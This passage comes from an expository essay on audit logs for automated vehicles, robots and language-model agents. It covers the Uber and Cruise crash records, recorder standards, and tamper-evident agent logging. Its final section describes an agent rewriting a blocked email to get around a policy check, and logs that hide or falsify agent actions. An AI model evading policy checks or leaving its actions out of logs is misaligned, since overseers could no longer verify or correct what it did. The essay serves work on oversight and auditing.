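The published table also omits information. It lists only changes, so the reader has to assume that each value lasted until the next one. A single row covers more than a second of switching between "vehicle" and "other". The table gives one label at a time without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the system rated a bicycle as almost certain or only slightly more likely than a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system's path prediction used many more factors than the table shows.

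After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, to drop action suppression, and to brake even when braking could only soften a collision. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² deceleration limit stayed the same, that change alone would shorten the stopping distance at 45 mph to about 32 m, by the earlier arithmetic. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly when she was about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

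This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself and had already studied the crash closely, and the software could still fail in a different one. The new version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history. Uber reported that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

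### What the Cruise car recorded

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what its staff had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's report redacted. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, so they could see the car's beliefs and plans together.

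*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. The table lists its main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian. Nobody was in the Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan was travelling beside it, in the lane to its left.

| Seconds | What happened | What the system believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | She is crossing the Cruise car's lane, against the signal | Predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
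| −4.8 | She has moved into the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that are consistent with a collision, but does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Keeps its speed at about 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her along | Stops tracking her, then picks her up only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
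| −0.25 | She is directly in front of the car | Commands braking and steering, because the space ahead is occupied |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | Looks for a place to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her | Carries out the pullover |
| 5.8 | Her legs are obstructing a wheel | Detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop |
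| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | Stopped |

Until the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car had more accurate information about the pedestrian than the Uber car ever had about the one in Tempe. It had classified her correctly, tracked her for about 35 seconds, and correctly predicted that she would clear its lane. Koopman nevertheless points to a possible breach of California's traffic law, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane. Her path justified the plan to accelerate only if nothing unexpected happened to her.

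### The collision that the system never considered

At 4.8 seconds before impact, the car's software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. Exponent's report for Cruise explains that the software compared each path only with the car's own planned path, and neither conflicted with it. The software had no step that compared the two predicted paths with each other.

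A search of the log for predicted collisions between other road users would therefore have returned nothing. No entry was false, and the later plan to keep driving was consistent with every stored belief. The Cruise car still had both predictions but did not combine them, so an auditor could have found the problem only by combining them and drawing the missing conclusion. In the Tempe case, by contrast, the software had stopped using evidence.

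Considering the first collision might not have prevented the second. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It braked about half a second later. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so reacting to that impact would have left much more time, and Exponent's conclusion seems too cautious given its own calculation. Koopman criticises the report for comparing the car sometimes with an ideal machine and sometimes with a human driver who could not have reacted as quickly.

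### The side impact that did not happen

When the Cruise car detected a collision, it estimated how serious the collision was, what it had hit, and whether the contact was at the front, rear, left or right. These estimates determined how it would stop. In this crash, the tracking data put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the system recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her. Koopman notes that the car's own body had largely hidden her from the lidar.

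The right response to a frontal collision like this was an emergency stop, but the system had recorded a side impact, so it chose an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over out of the way of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system determined that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. It began moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

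Cruise's rules called for the car to pull over after a side impact if it was in an unacceptable place to stop, and it did. Its plan and action were consistent with its belief, but the belief was false, and acting on it caused further injury. An auditor can still object to the rules. The system treated every object other than a vehicle as if it might be a person, which was a reason to allow for the possibility that the car had hit someone. Koopman argues that a car in that position should wait for a remote operator to look at the scene before it moves. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

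The unstable classification mattered less than it had in Tempe because the rules treated all small objects alike. Exponent found that it did not affect what the car did after the collision, but that the mistaken location and the map error did.

The car's sensors had also collected evidence against its account of the collision. It had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away who disappeared just after another car hit her. Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with forgetting her. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them after the collision.

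### What stopped the car

The car stopped because one of its wheels was not turning as it should. Her body resisted the car's motion, which triggered the traction control about 3.8 seconds after the impact. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged from that of the others. At 5.8 seconds the difference was large enough for the system to enter a *degraded state*, a mode the car uses when it detects that part of its equipment has failed, and this ended the pullover. Exponent's report for Cruise calls the response an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest, and Koopman thinks this mode slows the car gradually.

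The pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Stopping was the right action, but the log shows that the system stopped for a suspected fault in the car and still had no belief that a person was underneath. Someone who saw only the stop might have concluded that the system had detected her.

### What the regulators saw

Within seconds of the collision, the car sent a three-second video of it to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. At 9:32 p.m., three minutes after the crash, it sent a 14-second video. Both videos ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Contractors at the centre had connected to the car while it was still moving, and one later said that you could see and hear the bumps. But Cruise's crisis team worked at first from the 14-second video, which showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, and focused on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise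 car.

A 45-second video from nine cameras, which did show the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, when it finished processing the rest of the data. By then, a Cruise engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had driven forward with the pedestrian beneath it, and had told colleagues so at 3:45. Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. But Cruise's press team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

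Before its meeting with Cruise on 3 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, emailed questions about the car's beliefs as well as its actions. It asked how the car had moved before and after the impact, what path the system had predicted for the pedestrian, and whether the system or a remote assistant could have known that she was trapped. Cruise's staff decided to play the full video and wait for questions. The connection kept failing during the meeting, and nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the full video later that day, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it filed one day and ten days after the crash.

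Even if Cruise had shown the video without any problems, NHTSA's questions would have been only partly answered. A video can show that the car moved off again with someone underneath, but not that the car had recorded a side impact or that a map error had made it reject the place where it had stopped. The regulators needed Cruise to explain those log entries.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed Cruise's driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's employees maintained that they had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had played it or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Cruise could reconstruct what its car had predicted 4.8 seconds before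 a collision, but had no comparable record of what it had shown the DMV the next morning. Police, fire and transport officials in San Francisco saw the full video on 3 October without connection problems and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an adversarial attitude towards them. It interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It worked for Cruise and General Motors jointly, and Smith (2024), in a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Koopman disputes the report's explanation that a paralegal with little oversight left the dragging out of the one-day report. He points to messages in which Cruise's deputy general counsel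 and its communications director approved a draft that omitted it. He could not check the blacked-out passages, and he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions. Its chief executive left, and nine other people left in December 2023 because of how the company had handled the crash. Cruise had already recalled the software in 950 cars. The NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, records Cruise's claim that a car with the updated software would have stayed still after the impact. As with Uber's simulation, the claim came from the manufacturer. Cruise had stopped operating by 2025, so its cars would not test the new software on public roads.

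### What an auditor could find in each log

A reader of the Uber log could spot trouble without knowing what the object was. The system kept switching its label for a single object between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and changed its predicted path several times, while the sensors tracked it steadily across the road. A simple check for unstable labels would have flagged the problem about two seconds before the last chance to stop within Uber's limits.

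The entries that led the Cruise car to drag the pedestrian would have passed a check of whether the car acted on its beliefs. They recorded a side impact and an unsuitable place to stop, and the car pulled over because of both. To discover that the beliefs were false, an auditor would have had to look at the camera images, or go back a few seconds to when the car was tracking the pedestrian and ask where she had gone.

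## What standards and laws require recorders to keep

Investigators could read what the cars in Tempe and San Francisco believed because Uber and Cruise had built software that recorded their beliefs. A manufacturer can comply with the rules while recording much less. Most recording standards and laws cover inputs, outputs and changes of mode, such as a driver taking over from the system. They let the manufacturer decide whether to record the state estimate and the plan.

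### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data". Some experimental robots have an *ethical governor*, a part of the software that checks possible actions against moral rules. A record of the governor's successive states would come close to a log of beliefs and plans. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), such a record would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

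The draft standard that followed five years later asks for less. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, define the recorder's contents for robots that interact with people. One *meta data* record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. One *data data* record counts the stored records and dates the oldest and newest. Everything else goes into *robot data* records, which describe what the robot was sensing and doing. Their main fields are:

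| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| botT | time on the robot's own clock | yes |
| actD | value commanded for a motor | no |
| actV | value the motor actually reached | no |
| irSe, tchS | infrared and touch sensor readings | no |
| camF, micI | camera still and sound clip | no |
| txtC, txtR | user's command and robot's reply | no |
| decC | code for the robot's next action, with a reason if there is one | no |
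| sysX | anything the manufacturer chooses | no |
| chkS | checksum for detecting errors in the record | yes |

The draft has no field for a state estimate or for a plan beyond the next action. Manufacturers could put both into sysX, but they don't have to, and they might use different formats. The separate fields for commanded and actual motor values would at least help an auditor detect failed brakes.

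The draft's sample record comes from a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The left wheel is at −175.54 and the right wheel at 102.09. Sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15, and the other six read 0.05. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". According to a comment beside the record, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right.

An auditor can see from this record that two sensors had responded to something and that the wheels were turning in opposite directions. But the comment is not stored, and the draft lets each manufacturer define its own codes, so the auditor needs the manufacturer's list to learn that 0020 means a left turn. The reason amounts to a belief, but it doesn't include a probability or a position.

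The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. It also provides for recording occasional events, such as a user's command. Once the recorder is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The draft's example recorder contains 400 records. If that were its full capacity, it would hold about the last 13 minutes at one record every two seconds.

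That could be too short for the accident that *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) uses to plan a trial. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor of her home. Her robot, which should have called for help, is wandering aimlessly, and bruises on her legs suggest that it ran into her. If the robot keeps recording as it wanders, it may overwrite its record of the fall before anyone arrives. The 2022 draft has no rule for preserving records after an accident.

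In the planned trial, an actor plays the woman, and people who know nothing about the accident in advance play the neighbour and a paramedic. Outside investigators then have one day to work out what happened from the recorder's data and the witnesses' written statements. Winkle and colleagues expected the data to include the robot's "perceived user status", which would help explain the missing call by showing whether the robot failed to notice the fall or noticed it and did nothing. The 2022 draft has no field for this belief.

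Winfield had meanwhile started building recorders. His early code for the e-puck, a small research robot, logs its two motors, eight infrared sensors, battery level and a decision code (*Back to Robot Coding part 2*, Robohub, 2021). He suggests adding a reason, such as "avoid obstacle right". In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), he writes that his project had developed and tested recorders for the e-puck and another robot, MIRO, but he gives no test results. The 2020 paper describes only a plan, so neither publication shows that investigators with such a recorder would find the right cause.

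The draft also makes the recorder passive. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues would like robots to use the data to answer "Why did you just do that?", as the kitchen robot in Munich could, but they acknowledge that a robot reading its own recorder would break this rule.

The IEEE 7001-2021 standard grades transparency instead of listing the fields a recorder must keep. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of several groups, including accident investigators. It doesn't require every system to meet the same level, so an investigator learns little about a recorder from a manufacturer's claim to follow the standard unless the manufacturer also states the level.

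### Recorders in automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157 requires a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) in cars with automated lane keeping, which can steer, brake and accelerate within a lane while the driver does something else. The DSSAD must record when the lane-keeping system turns on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious failure. These records can show whether the driver or the lane-keeping system was in control at a given moment, but not what the system believed was on the road.

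The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes these regulations, has since prepared broader guidance, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The forum endorsed it in June 2025. The document recommends timestamped entries when an automated feature turns on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back to a safer mode. The vehicle should also record data continuously on its motion and sensors around a collision or similar trigger.

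Sensor data would help an auditor judge what the vehicle could have detected. To learn how the software interpreted that data, someone would have to rerun the same version on it, which usually means asking the manufacturer. According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, by January 2026 the working group had moved its guidance into annexes of the planned UN rules on automated driving and expected to settle the last two points before meetings in June.

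Similarly, in China, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), a recommended standard, states that vehicles with an automated driving system shall carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). A mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, sets out what the recorder must do. Larger buses and lorries need a type that records whenever the automated system is active. The other type records particular events, including impacts and system requests for braking harder than 5 m/s².

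A braking request is part of the plan, so the Chinese rule covers somewhat more than inputs and outputs. But the request triggers a recording only if the system reacts to the danger. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian, or that suppresses braking as the Uber car did in Tempe, would not activate this trigger before the impact. A rule based on the system's beliefs could start a recording earlier, for instance when the system keeps changing its classification of a nearby object.

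### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks or major changes to the system, follow its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The article does not mention beliefs or plans, but the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can record them if it considers them relevant to these purposes.

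Article 12 sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German association of electrical engineers, these systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could use this log to look for false matches, but it may not show which people the system missed, because the minimum does not include faces that the system failed to match. The minimum also does not include the system's confidence in each match.

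Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. Article 21 lets national authorities demand access to a provider's logs if they give reasons.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems mostly do not apply to cars, which it leaves to vehicle legislation.

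Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write one on logging. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft of that standard, defines an event as any change of state, including an expected change that does not happen. This would cover the door robot's change in belief from 0.50 to 0.82, as well as a car's failure to brake. But to log the failure to brake, the recorder would need to get the expectation of braking from something other than the planner at fault.

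Under the draft, providers choose which events to log according to the risks and need not log every event. The draft describes the purpose of traceability under Article 12 as letting an authority or the provider verify from the logs that the system was operating like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A system that misjudged a pedestrian because it followed its designers' rules could pass that test.

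CEN's draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems generally. The draft of that standard that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment lists items that logs "can include", such as sensor data, snapshots of the system's state, predictions and decisions. Beliefs could fall under several of these headings, but the list is optional. According to VDE's summary, the same draft requires logs to contain details of errors and how the system handled them, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. These records are useful when the software detects an error, but the door robot's software had none to report when it discarded a sensor reading and still delivered its parcel.

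The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to explain and justify, in their technical documentation, how they decided which events were relevant and which to log. An auditor who finds no beliefs in a log should at least be able to learn from that documentation why the provider left them out.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reported that month that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and the European standard was out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, also lists the 2026 text of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final European draft. The two European versions are due to be published in May and June 2027, so providers may have only about half a year to apply them before the first duties begin.

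### Guidance for software agents

The clearest call for plan logs comes from a consensus report that AI researchers, developers and government institutes produced after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its companion report on AI agents recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its use of other software, its outputs and the outcomes. It also recommends logging *reasoning traces*, which should cover how the agent divided its goal into smaller ones, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

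A record of rejected plans would be valuable to an auditor. If the parcel robot had logged that it considered the detour and rejected it as too slow, the auditor could check that reasoning. If the log did not mention the detour, the robot may never have considered it. A record of how retrieved information influenced a plan would help the auditor judge whether the plan follows from a belief. The other instruments do not explicitly require a record of that link.

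The Singapore report is guidance, not law, and its contributors call it a scientific rather than a policy document. It doesn't recommend listing the agent's current beliefs or their probabilities. Even a complete trace could mislead an auditor, as any chain of thought could.

### The requirements compared

A dash means that the provisions described above set no terms on that point.

| Instrument | Status | Beliefs recorded? | Plans recorded? | Retention | Who may read it |
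|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box | draft for comment, 2022 | only as an optional reason | next action, optional | until newer records overwrite it | not covered |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | published standard | depends on level | depends on level | — | accident investigators are one of its groups |
| UN Regulation 157 | binding where adopted | no | no, only changes of control and manoeuvres | depends on storage and national law | depends on national law |
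| UN guidance on automated driving | endorsed in 2025, moving into planned rules | not by name | fallback responses only | a defined period | authorised parties |
| GB 44497-2024 | mandatory in China | not a trigger for event records | hard braking requests trigger a record | — | — |
| EU AI Act | duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | not by name | not by name | at least six months | providers, deployers, and authorities on request |
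| prEN 18229-1 | draft for comment, May 2026 | if the provider's risk assessment calls for it | same | for irreversible harm, until people can identify and attribute it | authorities and providers |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | final draft, June 2026 | optional | optional | long term only where law or regulation requires it | people with permission under the system's governance rules |
| Singapore guidance on agents | voluntary, 2026 | influence of retrieved information | goal decomposition and rejected plans | no period given | authorised parties, and users through an audit interface |

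### Reasons to record less

Privacy is a serious objection to a full log, especially in a home. The ethical black box can store camera images, sound and everything a user says to the robot. ISO/IEC's draft lets providers limit what they collect or how long they keep it, and remove identifying details. But Winkle and colleagues expect the user's interactions with the robot to be crucial to an investigation. Recording beliefs could somewhat reduce this conflict between privacy and investigation. An entry such as "user on floor, probability 0.9" reveals much less than a video of her. It still concerns her health, though, and without the video nobody could check whether the robot had reason to believe it.

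Logging also takes up storage and can slow a system down, according to ISO/IEC's draft. This is more of a problem for images than for explicit state variables. In one example in the ethical black box draft, a single camera image takes 307,200 bytes. The sample decision and its reason take 27 characters, so the recorder could store over 10,000 such entries in the space of one image. Mösenlechner and colleagues found that logging every change to their robot's fluents did not noticeably slow it. Storage and speed are bigger problems for a neural network with no such variables, because a complete record would include a huge number of activations.

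Manufacturers may also worry that a detailed log would reveal to competitors how their software works. Regulators can address this by restricting access to the log instead of leaving data out. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, lists access for authorised parties, protection against tampering, and safeguards for personal or sensitive information among the emerging UN expectations. Even with access, investigators may be unable to interpret the entries without the company's help, as with the black box's private decision codes.

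A common format would make investigators less dependent on manufacturers. SAE, a body of vehicle engineers, defines a minimum set of data and a common record format in its recommended practice *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). SAE's reason is that when nobody is driving, the automated system "could be the only witness" of a collision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* argues that regulators should mandate a single recorder standard for driverless cars, with different standards for other uses.

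Such a format is easier to write for wheel speeds than for beliefs, because the meaning of a label that records a belief depends on the software that uses it. Two cars might both record an object as "other", but only one might then treat it as stationary, as the Uber car did. A standard that included beliefs would therefore have to require manufacturers to document how their software uses each label, as well as record the label.

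## Logs of language-model agents and what they can prove

An agent built on a language model describes its surroundings and intentions in ordinary sentences, not with fixed labels like the Uber car's "other". A developer can save these sentences as easily as any other text. An auditor then has to find out whether the saved text is complete and whether it was true when the agent wrote it.

### What the log can capture

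A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the *harness*, turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of tools and the history so far. The model may write out reasoning, and then it either answers or requests a tool call, such as sending an email to a given address. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. The model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so an agent that works for days has to save notes in files or a database, its *memory*, and reload them later.

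All of this text passes through the harness, which can log it. The activations that produced the text usually stay with the company that runs the model. The logged reasoning may also be incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions of developers using coding agents. Only 670 sessions had separate reasoning entries, and the median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the agents' software had saved summaries.

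The entry below is an invented example of one step in a well-kept log. The agent summarises case files and emails documents for a law firm.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Step and time | 14, at 10:02:14 |
| Evidence seen | user's request (entry 9), contact list (entry 12) |
| Stated belief | Ms Ortiz is the outside counsel on this case, and version 3 of the summary is final |
| Stated plan | email her version 3, then tell the user |
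| Tool call | send_email(to: Ms Ortiz, attachment: summary, version 3) |
| Result | mail server accepted the message at 10:02:15 |

An auditor can make all four comparisons. Entries 9 and 12 show whether the evidence supported the belief, and the firm can confirm who its outside counsel was. The plan follows from the belief, and the tool call carries out the plan. But the entry gives no probability for the belief and no costs, so the auditor can't calculate, as they could for the door robot, whether the agent should have checked the contact list again.

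Many logs record only whole messages, so the belief and the plan have to be separated afterwards, which introduces errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model extract the planned steps from agents' messages. When they checked 171 of these steps by hand, 33 were not in the messages.

### Coverage and fidelity

A log can list every action and still be of little use. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records each call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. They propose two measures to distinguish missing entries from missing detail:

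- action coverage = relevant actions with any information in the log / all relevant actions
- record fidelity = the share of necessary fields that the log preserves, averaged over the actions it covers

Relevant actions are those that a policy might govern, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. Suppose an agent queries a customer database ten times, and an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each query: the tool, the time, the query text and the returned data. If the log records all ten queries but only the tool and the time for each, its coverage is 10/10 = 1 and its fidelity is 2/4 = 0.5. The auditor can tell that the agent used the database ten times, but not whose records it read. A log with complete entries for six queries and nothing about the other four has a coverage of 0.6 and a fidelity of 1.

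One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the log omits queries, for example, nobody can tell whether the agent obeyed a rule against reading medical records. Leaving out stages of an action causes a similar problem. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a second attempt to get around the policy.

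Both measures concern actions, so a log could score 1 on each without containing any beliefs or plans. The coverage formula also divides by the number of actions that took place, which an auditor can't learn from the log.

Nian and colleagues did not calculate these scores for existing systems. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the 617, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the scan is weak evidence about logging, because a program can have an insecure tool and still record every use of it.

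The evidence that better logging is practical is more direct. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a policy and writes a signed record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes at least a second to reply. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The same research group built Aegis and the scanner, and has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent.

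### Hash chains and anchoring

A log is also of little use if someone can rewrite it after an accident. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that exposes later changes. The recorder uses a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same fingerprint.

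Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The example below uses invented four-character fingerprints; real ones are usually 64 characters long.

| Entry | Action | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read case file | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | email summary to counsel | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | email invoice to client | b204 | 59fa |

If someone changes "counsel" to "client" in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint changes from b204 to, say, 3d90, and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger has to put 3d90 into entry 3, which changes that entry's fingerprint, and then update every later entry in the same way. A computer can do this quickly, so a chain alone won't stop someone who controls the whole file.

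The solution is to give a fingerprint to somebody outside. If another party already holds 59fa, a rewritten log that ends in anything else is exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this for batches of 100 entries. The recorder combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint M is left for the batch. It then calculates

R(t) = H(M(t) followed by R(t − 1))

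where H is the hash function, t is the number of the batch and R(t − 1) is the result for the previous batch. The recorder publishes R(t) on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can easily alter. This is called *anchoring*. Nothing in the published fingerprint reveals what the agent did. To prove later that an entry belonged to a batch, the operator needs to supply only that entry and about seven other fingerprints, instead of all hundred entries.

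Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows the share of tampering they detected after adding each layer of protection.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
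| Write a second version of events | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect when the last entry was edited or deleted, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. Only anchoring revealed a complete second version of events, because each version was consistent on its own.

With full protection, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took up to about 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch. At the assumed prices, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less but leave recent entries unprotected for longer. At one event per second, batches of 100 give an intruder up to 100 seconds to change an entry before the recorder anchors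 it. Most of the test events were synthetic, although five short logs from a real coding agent showed a similar pattern of overhead.

Each of the recorder's entries has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The recorder deliberately omits reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the form of this text varies between models, that logging it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid it. An auditor could therefore compare the proposed action with the command that ran, but would find no stated belief and no plan beyond the next action.

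### A sealed log can still be false

Hash chains and anchoring show that nobody changed an entry after the recorder sealed it, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If the door robot's software discards a "closed" reading and records a belief of 0.95, sealing the log preserves that mistake.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify even when its records are false. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

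Records can also be incomplete when no one has interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it dropped replies for this reason or because of an invalid argument. The saved record looks complete to an auditor but lacks part of the plan, because the missing replies contained actions the model had meant to take.

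Dai and colleagues also used a language model to check 16 agent frameworks and found that, in every one, only the harness, or the software running it, wrote the record. A second model gave the same verdict for 15 of the frameworks and partial credit to the other.

### Three logged emails out of four

If only an agent's software writes to its log, the log cannot confirm some statements about the agent, such as a firm's claim that a person approved every email the agent sent. This is true however well the log is sealed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves it by comparing two possible histories.

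| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | A and B, both approved | A and B, both approved, and C, not approved |
| Agent's log | A, B | A, B |
| Mail gateway's log | A, B | A, B, C |
| Firm's statement | true | false |

The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both. Since "true" would be wrong in History 2 and "false" would be wrong in History 1, the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because leaving out email C changes none of the entries the software signed.

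The proof assumes that the agent's log may omit actions but contains no false entries. Dai and colleagues' modified harness did log some actions that never happened, but this strengthens the conclusion, since a log that may also contain false entries can prove even less.

Zhao and colleagues apply the argument to an invented teaching example about a law firm's document agent like the one above. The firm requires every external email with an attachment to have a permission that a person approved beforehand and that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor has the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of permissions, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

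The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three emails, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software doesn't log, the software may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no permission that matches the fourth email, but the auditor can't conclude that the agent broke the rule, because the agent may not have sent that email. The gateway's log could show whether it did if it also recorded which program sent each email.

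Another email in the case is enough to disprove the firm's statement. The agent's log contains it, along with a confirmation that someone clicked in the agent's chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, has no permission for it. To confirm the statement, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log with a permission.

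### Comparing two records

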